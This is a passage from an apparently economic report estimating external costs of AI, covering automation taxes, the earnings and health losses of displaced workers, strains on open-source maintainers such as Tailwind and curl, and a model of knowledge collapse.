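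In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate how much US taxes favour automation over labour. They estimate an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculate that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%, but would raise welfare by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more have less free time.

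If Congress left existing taxes alone, an automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.1%. A firm would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than about 10%. The firm in the example saves exactly 10%, so it would keep the worker. The tax does little harm because it prevents only the automation that saves the least. But it is a second-best remedy, and Acemoglu and colleagues find no need for it in their main model when labour and capital taxes are at the right levels.

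Acemoglu co-authored a later study of US automation since 1980, which daily.dev summarises. It found that firms often automated jobs that paid a wage premium, meaning more than the workers' qualifications would earn elsewhere, and that this choice offset 60% to 90% of the potential productivity gains from automation. Many of the office jobs that AI could take over also pay well, but these figures describe earlier machines and software, so they may not apply to AI.

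### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the fact that displaced workers move to new work slowly and cannot borrow much in the meantime. Automation lowers their income most in the early years, when they have run out of savings and credit. Firms have no reason to consider this when they decide how fast to automate.

Suppose a worker who normally spends $60,000 a year needs a year to retrain and has only $20,000 to live on during that year. The lost income is $40,000. If the worker could borrow, they could spread the loss over 20 years and spend $58,000 in each, ignoring interest. If they can't, they spend $20,000 in the first year and $60,000 in each of the other 19. On the common assumption that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much to spend, this is as bad as losing about $64,000 spread evenly over the 20 years.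 The inability to borrow therefore adds about $24,000 to the cost, and nobody gains that $24,000.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a government that can tax automation but cannot fully make up for displaced workers' limited ability to borrow should slow automation down, even if it does not care about inequality. Even a single firm acting alone would automate too fast, so competition does not cause the problem.

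The size of the benefit is less clear. The 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi gave a welfare gain of 4% from the best policy, and important gains even where social insurance is generous. The published abstract replaces the number with "meaningful welfare gains", so 4% is best cited as the working paper's estimate. Both versions conclude that the best speed of automation is considerably slower than the speed firms choose. The model's figures come from the decline of routine jobs such as welding and filing since the 1970s, and AI could displace people faster or slower.

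### When laid-off workers are also customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, first posted in March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue more broadly that when a firm replaces workers, it reduces sales for its whole industry, because workers spend their wages. The firm keeps all the savings on labour, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. A task costs w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs an extra kα. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

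ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N. It keeps going until the saving on the next task no longer covers the integration cost and its own share of the lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose together to make their combined profit as large as possible, they would count all the lost sales and stop earlier, at α = (s − ℓ) / k. A tax on each automated task makes each firm stop there by itself if it equals the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

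τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and four firms, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces spending by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm bears a quarter of that loss, or 0.0875, so it automates 0.7 − 0.0875, or about 61%, of its tasks. If the four firms decided together, they would automate 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%. A tax of 0.35 × 3/4 = 0.2625 per task would bring each firm down to that level. For a job that pays $60,000, the tax would be $15,750.

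| Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35%, the joint optimum | +0.061 | 0.76 |
| 61%, what firms choose | +0.027 | 0.57 |

Workers and owners are both better off when firms automate 35% than when they automate 61%. But a firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up the savings from automating. An agreement would not hold for the same reason. If three of the four firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would each automate 44%, the fourth would still automate 61%, and each of the three would gain by breaking the deal. A tax on profits does not help either, because it takes the same share of whatever the firm earns and so doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable.

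The result is sensitive to the number of firms and to how much of their pay workers recover:

| Change to the example | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 35% | 0.26 |
| One firm | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 100 firms | 70% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Workers recover 70% of their pay, not 30% | 66% | 55% | 0.11 |
| Workers recover all of it | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Workers find jobs paying 20% more | 73% | 80% | −0.08, a subsidy |

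A monopolist needs no automation tax because it bears all the lost sales itself. If workers move to better-paid jobs, automation raises spending, but each firm captures only part of that benefit, so firms automate too little. The right tax could therefore be large, zero or negative, depending mostly on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay.

### Whether the lost spending really disappears

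The model treats ℓ as a loss to society, which is hard to justify without further assumptions. Firms in the basic version always sell everything they make, so when spending falls, only the price falls. The remaining customers get the same goods for less. The paper measures welfare by adding up profits and workers' incomes in money terms, which leaves out that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the omission when they discuss AI that raises output, noting that their measure understates how much more people can buy.

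The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this in an extension. If owners spend half their profits there, firms in the example automate 56% of tasks instead of 61%, and the joint optimum stays at 35%. They consider even half generous, because rich owners tend to save an extra dollar or spend it on luxuries, and a company that makes cheap furniture can't quickly switch to making yachts. This is a good reason to expect furniture makers to lose sales, but if owners do buy yachts, boatyards gain what furniture makers lose, and the loss is again pecuniary. Lost spending is an external cost only if it disappears from the whole economy, and the model can't show whether it does because it covers only one industry.

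Two other extensions test whether market forces close the gap. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but they close the gap completely only if pay falls to the cost of AI. More productive AI widens the gap because each firm automates in the hope that higher output will win it a larger share of sales. When they all do so, no firm's share changes.

The most serious objection is that, in a smoothly working economy, falling interest rates would offset the lost spending. Automation shifts income to owners, who save more of it than workers do, and the extra saving lowers interest rates until other people borrow and invest enough to replace that spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in this case the effect is pecuniary and justifies no tax. They argue that the loss is real when rates are already close to zero and cannot fall far enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow.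 An analyst who has already counted the cost of workers being unable to borrow, as in Beraja and Zorzi's argument, would double-count it by including it here.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds a central bank to a similar argument. If policy does not respond, automation moves income from workers to capital owners, who spend less of it, and output falls even though productivity has risen. If the central bank cuts rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption rises later because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

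Automation can create two problems for the central bank. It lowers the demand for labour, so full employment at first requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices instead, and the bank must choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour employment subsidies or lower labour taxes, which both hold down employers' costs and support workers' spending. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

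The tax formula is best read as an upper limit on this kind of cost. If lower interest rates replaced 90% of the lost spending, the charge in the example would fall from 0.26 to about 0.03 of a wage. In a deep slump with rates at zero, most of the 0.26 could be justified. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have so far been too few to test the theory. Falling profits in industries where many competing firms are all cutting staff would be evidence for it, since cheaper production normally raises profits.

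The newsletter Unpopular Front recognises in the argument Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do things that harm them all, but it considers a tax too timid and wants society to decide together how fast to automate. In the model, however, a tax set at the right level already produces the best outcome, so the case for planning investment needs a justification from outside the model. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the premise and calls fears of mass unemployment a "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistake of thinking there is only a fixed amount of work to do (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). Farm machinery eliminated about a third of US jobs, and the workers moved to factories and offices. Spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial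 analysts grew by 1.5 million.

Although George's firm has billions of dollars invested in AI, the history is sound. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks work will run out, at least as long as people do some tasks better or more cheaply than AI. But Beraja and Zorzi already assume that displaced workers eventually find new jobs, so the history does little to rebut them, especially since the 1.5 million analysts were mostly different people from the million bookkeepers.

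### Countries that import their AI

Automation can also leave a country worse off even as the world as a whole gains. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a foreign company with market power. Firms that adopt the AI ignore both the fall in wages as displaced workers crowd into other industries and the loss to the country when their AI fees go abroad.

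Suppose a country's firms replace workers who cost $100 million a year with AI that costs $90 million. The workers move to other jobs, where they produce and earn $70 million. The firms gain $10 million and the workers lose $30 million, so the country loses $20 million a year. If the AI costs its foreign supplier only $20 million to run, the supplier makes a profit of $70 million and the world is $50 million better off. The country's finance ministry could reasonably record a loss of $20 million. An estimate of AI's external cost to the world should include the workers' $30 million loss and count the supplier's profit separately, as a benefit.

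A higher price for AI would not necessarily protect workers. It discourages firms from adopting AI, but it also makes the goods workers buy more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton show that in some cases displaced workers are worse off when cheap AI arrives, and worse off still when the supplier raises its price.

### What people lose after a layoff

Most of the evidence on the cost of losing a job comes from mass layoffs, because workers laid off when a plant closes have usually done nothing to cause it. Researchers compare these workers' later earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs.

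In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania employment records and found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25% of their annual earnings. Their earnings had begun to fall before they left. On a $60,000 salary, a 25% loss is $15,000 a year. If it lasted 20 years, its present value would be about $187,000 at a 5% discount rate, or a little over three years' pay.

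Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men across the United States. Over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' earnings.

A weak job market therefore doubles the cost of a layoff. A firm that lays people off when jobs are scarce also imposes an external cost, because the added job seekers make the search longer for everyone else. If AI displaced people in many industries at once, the average cost per displaced worker would rise along with the number displaced.

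These studies cover people who had been with their employers for years and had the most to lose, so they would overstate the loss of someone who had started a few months earlier. If AI lowers pay across an entire occupation, the studies would also miss part of its effect, because they compare displaced workers with those who kept their jobs, whose pay would have fallen too.

Layoffs also damage health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania employment records to death records. Among men who had worked for the same employer for years, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that smaller increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Most of these men lost their jobs during a severe industrial decline,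 so the effect could well be smaller for office workers in a strong job market.

### One worker's case

Suppose a 40-year-old long-time employee earning $60,000 a year loses their job to AI while unemployment is low. If the loss equals 1.4 years of earnings, as Davis and von Wachter estimate, the lost gross pay has a present value of $84,000. Suppose $20,000 of that comes from four months without work and $64,000 from lower pay in later jobs.

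Taxpayers bear part of this $84,000 loss. At a tax rate of 30%, within Acemoglu and colleagues' range, the government loses $25,200 in revenue. If it also pays $8,000 in unemployment benefit, taxpayers bear $33,200 and the worker bears $50,800. These shares add up to $84,000, so the lost taxes and the benefit are not an extra loss.

The fiscal loss does create one additional cost, because the government has to replace the $33,200 with other taxes, which discourage work and investment. If each dollar raised wastes 30 cents this way, the extra cost is about $10,000. It is somewhat less if the people who gain from automation pay tax on their gains.

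To price the effect on health, suppose that the worker's normal risk of death is 2 in 1,000 a year. A 50% rise in the first year adds 1 in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 at a value of a statistical life of $10 million. A 10% rise in each of the next 19 years adds $2,000 a year. Discounted at 5%, the total is about $34,000.

| Loss | Amount | Real cost to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost during four months without work | $20,000 | Yes, less whatever the free time is worth |
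| Lower pay in later jobs | $64,000 | Only if the worker produces less there |
| Higher risk of death | $34,000 | Yes |
| Waste caused by raising other taxes | $10,000 | Yes |

The $64,000 in lower pay is the hardest item to classify. If the worker spent 15 years learning one company's systems and that knowledge is useless elsewhere, the lower pay reflects lower output, and the loss is real. The loss is also real if the old job paid a premium, as the $30 job did in the earlier example. But if pay is lower only because many displaced people are competing for the same jobs, their new employers and those employers' customers gain what the workers lose, and the loss is pecuniary. The real cost of this layoff is therefore between $64,000 and $128,000. In a weak job market, the loss of pay alone would be $168,000. None of these figures includes the extra hardship of a worker who cannot borrow.

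Whether the layoff benefits society overall depends on how much the firm saves. If AI does the job for $40,000 a year, the firm saves $20,000 a year, worth about $249,000 over 20 years at a 5% discount rate. That is well above the cost to others, so society gains even though the worker loses. If AI costs $55,000 a year, the firm saves only $5,000 a year, worth about $62,000 over the same period. That is slightly less than the low estimate of the cost to others, but the firm will still replace the worker because it ignores that cost.

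Employers may already pay part of the cost of job losses. Severance pay shifts some of the worker's loss to the firm, and in the United States an employer's unemployment insurance tax usually rises when its former staff claim benefits. These payments reduce any further charge that would be justified.

People who keep their jobs may also find their work less satisfying once they know that a machine could do it, which *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) calls a "meaning externality". A developer might even profit from publicly demonstrating its machine, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive. In Gans's model, employers have to compensate workers with higher pay if wages adjust fully, and otherwise workers bear part of the loss. Economists could in principle value this loss with stated preference surveys that ask how much pay people would give up for work that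 a machine could not do.

### How many jobs AI has cost so far

US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them, according to figures that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

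Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. A company that hired too many people has good reason to blame AI, since this makes the cuts look like progress. Other companies replace people with AI without saying so, or stop hiring.

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find little change. Lichtenberg lists several that were available by May 2026:

- A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found no meaningful change in total employment from AI adoption.
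- In surveys reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years.
- A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases.
- The Yale Budget Lab described a labour market that "largely reflects stability".

These findings are consistent with the layoff announcements. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 55,000 lost jobs are about 0.03% of the total, far too few to show up in national employment figures. The surveys also count firms rather than workers, and the firms that reported an effect may employ many more people than average, so the surveys don't show that 90% of workers are unaffected.

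A Stanford study of narrower groups finds a larger effect. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The study also found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people instead of replacing them. This suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. The layoff studies are a poor guide to the cost of that, because a graduate who never gets the job has no long service to lose but may miss the training it would have provided. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from other changes in those years, such as the sharp fall in technology hiring after the pandemic.

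Other effects may appear in pay before they appear in job counts. Fornaro and Wolf cite 2026 studies in which Yotzov and colleagues found that AI was leading firms to replace workers with capital, and Minniti and colleagues found that labour's share of income had fallen. A falling labour share is mostly a transfer, but it is what we would expect if the argument about lost customers is right.

All of this evidence is somewhat out of date. Employment studies published in the spring cover firms that used weaker AI than firms can buy now, so they are of little use for predicting job losses in 2027.

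Multiplying the cost of the single layoff, $64,000 to $128,000, by the 55,000 job cuts gives $3.5 billion to $7 billion for 2025. This is the present value of losses that would last for decades. The estimate is too high if employers exaggerated the role of AI, or if most of the workers were young or had recently joined. It also leaves out beginners whom firms never hired and cuts that employers did not attribute to AI. The number of jobs is the weakest part of the calculation, so better records of why firms cut jobs or stop hiring would improve the estimate more than another study of what a layoff costs.

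## Costs to open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change. Economists call such a resource a commons, because many people use it and contribute to it but nobody has to pay for it. A project's maintainers fix bugs, answer questions and review changes that others propose. Many are volunteers who earn something indirectly, since a well-known project can lead to a better job or consulting work. Some sell add-ons such as a hosted version. Companies also pay employees to work on projects they depend on.

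Many of these rewards start when a programmer reads a project's documentation and then notices the paid version, reports a bug or recommends the project to others. An AI coding agent can choose a package, install it and write the code around it without its user knowing which package it chose. The maintainer gains a user but may never get a visit, a bug report or a sale. If maintainers give up as a result, the loss to everyone who relies on their software, including people who never use AI, is an external cost.

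### How AI could shrink the supply

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, model this problem. "Vibe coding" is their term for letting an AI agent choose and assemble the software. The model works as follows:

1. A developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out poor and a few are excellent.
2. The developer learns the quality and decides whether to share the package. Sharing has a fixed cost, for documentation and upkeep, and earns a reward for each user.
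3. Each user picks a package and then uses it either directly or through AI. The share who use AI is v.
4. Developers keep entering until the expected reward only just covers the cost of building.

AI makes each package easier to use. It also makes new packages cheaper to build, because developers build software out of other software. But people who use a package through AI bring its maintainer no reward, so if they make up a share v of users, the average reward per user falls to (1 − v) of its old level.

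If a share v of users switches to AI, the number of shared packages falls to (1 − v) of its old level. For a given number of users, the total reward to developers is fixed. With the paper's parameter values, half of that total covers the cost of building packages and half covers the cost of sharing them. If 70% of users switch, the total falls by 70% and supports 70% fewer shared packages. Many good packages disappear along with the bad ones, because developers decide whether to start before they know how good their package will be.

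The benefit to users depends on three things:

Benefit = average quality × ease of use × (number of packages)^(1/σ)

Here σ measures how easily one package can replace another, and θ measures how readily users switch between direct use and AI. The paper sets σ at 1.5 and θ at 3 or 4. With θ = 3 and v = 0.7, ease of use rises by a factor of 0.3^(−1/3), or 1.49. Having fewer packages to choose from multiplies the benefit by 0.3^(1/1.5), or 0.45, and average quality falls by 5%. The new benefit is 0.95 × 1.49 × 0.45 = 0.64 of the old one, so users lose 36% of the benefit even though AI has made every remaining package easier to use. With θ = 4, they lose 43%.

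### What maintainers would need to earn

The same paper also models a more hopeful case, in which developers use AI to build packages but everyone else still uses those packages directly. Development gets cheaper and the reward per user does not change. With the same parameter values, developers start 16% more projects, and average quality and the benefit to users each rise by 5%. The number of shared packages stays the same because the total reward to developers has not grown.

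What decides between the two cases is the assumption that AI users bring maintainers no reward. The paper's formulas give these results when 70% of users work through AI and θ = 3, with the world before AI as 100%:

| Reward from an AI user, compared with a direct user | Average reward per user | Projects started | Packages shared | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 26% | 30% | 64% |
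| 35% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| 84% | 89% | 100% | 89% | 144% |
| 100% | 100% | 116% | 100% | 157% |

Koren and colleagues stress the third row. For developers to start as many projects as before, the average reward can fall by only 11%, so an AI user must bring in at least 84% of what a direct user does. That test is stricter than an estimate of harm needs, since users are no worse off than before AI as long as an AI user brings in at least about 35%. Between 35% and 100%, people who switch to AI still impose a cost on other users, but the gains from AI outweigh it.

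The same thresholds apply if AI users generate no reward for maintainers, but maintainers get 35% or 84% of their reward from sources that don't depend on how people use the software. Some funding of this kind exists. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2024 survey that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. They believe company and foundation funding provides well under 84% of maintainers' reward in many parts of open source. That is plausible, but 35% is much easier to reach.

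The 36% loss is best treated as an illustration, because the value of σ comes from a study of video games, θ comes from experiments with older coding tools, and the 70% rate of AI use is an assumption. The model also leaves out the possibility that an agent could write the missing code itself when no suitable package exists, which matters more as AI improves. That would make the loss of a small, simple package much less serious, though few users would want an agent to rewrite their encryption software.

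### Falling sales at Tailwind

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind it sells ready-made templates, and its chief executive, Adam Wathan, says that people find them only through the documentation. Wathan said that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. Wathan disclosed the layoffs while turning down a proposal to make the documentation easier for AI models to read.

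This looks like the model's main case, but lost visits may not explain the whole fall in revenue. If sales had fallen in proportion to visits, revenue would have dropped by about 40%. Leanware's *Tailwind's AI Crisis* mentions that Tailwind sells its templates as lifetime licences, so past customers have no need to buy again. AI can also write similar templates. When customers use those instead, they save most of what Tailwind loses, and the lost revenue is mainly a pecuniary effect. The external cost is what users of the free toolkit lose if one engineer cannot maintain it as well as four did.

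Evidence on other projects is mixed. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. Downloads of the packages the models often recommended rose sharply, but the engagement that maintainers rely on did not. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

In November 2026, the Linux Foundation published a study of 225 founders and enterprise leaders in commercial open source. Of these, 72% reported a net positive effect from AI, and nearly twice as many companies had opened up their core product in response to AI as had closed it. These companies often have sales staff and more than one source of revenue, so they depend less on people reading their documentation. The study also could not include companies that had already failed. The results therefore don't rule out serious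 harm to small projects that find customers through their documentation, as Tailwind did.

### Bug reports that cost more to check than to write

AI can also take up maintainers' time. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. It used to pay outsiders who found security flaws, because finding one took skill and effort. AI then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Koren and colleagues cite curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that 20% of the project's security reports in 2025 were worthless AI output. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026, after six years.

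Fake reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), though many people still think of them as the problem. Curl now gets a flood of accurate reports instead. It received hundreds in the months before October, all involving AI. Each takes hours or days to assess, according to the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). About ten a day arrived during one stretch of October, according to his weekly report of 24 October.

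Some of this cost passes to curl's users. The project had gone back to HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws privately, but since 26 October it has used the site only for serious flaws. It handles minor ones in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He describes the policy as a way for overloaded maintainers to survive.

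AI-assisted bug reports also do a lot of good. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimated that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. In November 2026, a free scan by Anthropic reported 45 security flaws in curl. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the change Anthropic suggested for the remaining one would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg calls the reports high quality but notes that they mostly concern problems no user has ever encountered.

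If each of the 45 reports took six hours to handle and a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, the total cost is $27,000. If curl has two billion installations, the fixes need to be worth only about a thousandth of a cent per installation to cover that cost. Closing five security holes could easily be worth that much, especially now that attackers can use AI to search for the same holes, so the scan probably made society better off.

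But $100 an hour may greatly understate the cost. Few people know curl's code well enough to judge a report, and trivial flaws take up time they could spend fixing serious ones or improving the program. The cost also depends on what would have happened without the scan. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws. If so, the scan affected the timing of the work more than the amount.

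In open-source software, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. TNW (2026) reports that models in one Anthropic programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, more than maintainers could patch. Such totals can count the same flaw more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered some of its published totals in November 2026 because many of its reports were duplicates.

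AI can also write fixes, but a person still has to check them. Some of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but most fixes took human effort, and 11 of the reported bugs were still open two weeks later. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes, partly because people were submitting AI-written changes they did not seem to understand. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes and that the Rust programming language project has banned vibe-coded ones.

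### Servers that AI crawlers overload

AI companies collect code and documentation with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. A badly designed crawler may download the same large files many times, and the project that runs the server pays for the traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the service more than $5,000. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, traffic for its downloadable files fell by 75%.

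The cost of crawler traffic is easier to measure than most, because a project can compare its bills before and after it blocks crawlers. Those bills leave out the time maintainers spend setting up defences, the time real visitors wait while a website checks that they are human, and server outages. But if a hosting company charges far more for traffic than it costs to supply, part of the bill is a transfer to that company. A few thousand dollars is trivial for a large foundation but can be a volunteer project's budget for a whole year. Published figures come mostly from projects with bad experiences, so multiplying them by the number of open-source projects would greatly overstate the total.

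### What AI companies have given back

AI companies have begun to pay for some of this work. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for open-source security. Anthropic also gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026) and $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation (Willison, 2026). These grants total $15.5 million, about 0.2% of the $7.7 billion that organisations already contribute each year.

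Gifts in kind are larger than cash gifts. TNW reports that Anthropic put $35 million of credits for its AI into a fund for open-source security. daily.dev's *Anthropic and OpenAI are battling for the best open source maintainers* describes Anthropic's offer to give up to 10,000 maintainers six months' free use of its AI, worth about $1,200 each. The offer would be worth $12 million if 10,000 maintainers accepted it. OpenAI has a similar scheme. These gifts are not equivalent to cash, because they cost the giver less than the list price and maintainers cannot pay rent with them.

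Most of this support also goes to security. It can help with the flood of bug reports, but it does little for a project whose customers have stopped visiting. When the Linux Foundation announced its $12.5 million, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He expected more from the help with sorting reports that the money would fund. Koren and colleagues propose that AI platforms pay maintainers according to how much the platforms' agents use each package, which would replace the lost reward much more directly.

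### What open-source software is worth

The best-known valuation is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. They put the "supply-side value" of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion and the "demand-side value" at $8.8 trillion, about 2,120 times as much (quoted in Willison 2025).

The supply-side value is what it would cost to rewrite every widely used package once. The demand-side value is what it would cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own, as The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains. If a package would cost $100,000 to write and 2,120 companies use it, its supply-side value is $100,000 and its demand-side value is $212 million. The ratio of demand-side to supply-side value is therefore roughly the average number of companies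 that use a package, weighted by what each package would cost to write.

Both estimates are replacement costs, so neither measures willingness to pay. The $4.15 billion figure will fall as AI makes programming cheaper, even if the software remains just as useful. The $8.8 trillion figure assumes that thousands of companies would each write the same code separately, when many would share one rewrite, buy a commercial product or do without. Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, called the paper "fundamentally flawed" in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* (2024), though he found parts of it helpful.

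The $8.8 trillion figure is the cost of rebuilding all open-source software, and the 36% figure is a modeled loss in users' benefit under assumed conditions. Multiplying them to get a cost of $3.2 trillion would be a serious mistake. AI may cause some maintainers to quit and others to fix bugs more slowly, so an estimate of its external cost needs the cost of a small decline, which neither figure gives.

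Suppose 10,000 companies use a package and its only maintainer quits. Together they could hire a replacement for $200,000 a year, or $20 per company. If nobody organises this and each company instead spends $3,000 on switching to another package, the total cost is $30 million. If AI raised the chance that the maintainer would quit by five percentage points, AI's expected external cost would be $10,000 a year in the first case and a one-off $1.5 million in the second. The cost depends on how many users a package has, how easily they can replace it and whether they can organise to pay a maintainer.

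Nobody has done this calculation for open source as a whole. It may be easier than it sounds, because about 3,000 developers account for around 95% of the $8.8 trillion, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. A survey that followed those developers' projects over several years could record who quit, how long security fixes took and where funding came from. It would cover most of the software that companies rely on and would be a much better basis for an estimate than either of the Harvard totals.

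## Costs to public knowledge

People have built up a vast stock of answers, explanations and facts on websites that anyone can read, such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. AI companies trained their models on this material, and someone who asks a model a question often has no reason to visit the site the answer came from.

Suppose a programmer spends an hour working out why a program crashes and posts the solution. Over the next few years, 200 people with the same problem save 15 minutes each, or 50 hours in total. This is a learning externality because the programmer did the work for private reasons but it also helped strangers. If a chatbot had solved the problem privately in one minute, the programmer would have saved 59 minutes but posted no solution for the other 200. Those people lose the 50 hours only if AI can't help them just as well.

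### How better AI could leave people knowing less

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, helps everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but no medicine can do little with that information.

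Learning about an individual case also produces general knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case helps the patient and adds slightly to what medicine knows, but is rewarded only for helping the patient. AI that gives good advice about individual cases reduces the reward for working through them, so people put less effort into learning. Their decisions improve at first, but over time they produce less new general knowledge, and the old knowledge goes out of date.

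In the model, a person's expected payoff is

Payoff = Δ_G·G(X) + Δ_X·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α / α

X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. G is the chance that an estimate with that precision is close enough to the truth to be useful. Δ_G is the value of general knowledge alone, and Δ_X is the extra value of getting both parts right. The last term is the cost of effort, e. The two precisions are

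Y = s + λe + τ

X in the next period = 1 / [1/(X + Ke) + d]

Here, s is what the person knows beforehand, λ is how much effort adds to it, and τ is the accuracy of AI. K is how much each person's effort adds to the shared stock, and d is how fast the world changes. Effort raises both precisions, but each person ignores the benefit to X because their own effort barely changes it.

The table gives the long-run result for one set of made-up values (α = 2, s = 0.5, λ = 1, K = 20, d = 0.25, Δ_G = 0 and Δ_X = 1):

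| AI accuracy (τ) | Effort | General part right | Own case right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.276 | 90% | 62% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 85% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 80% | 89% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 73% | 94% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 50% | 99% | 0.50 |

At an accuracy of 2, people make 80% less effort than without AI but are still much better off. At an accuracy of 6, they get their own case right 99% of the time but are worse off than without AI, because half the time they lack the general knowledge to use it.

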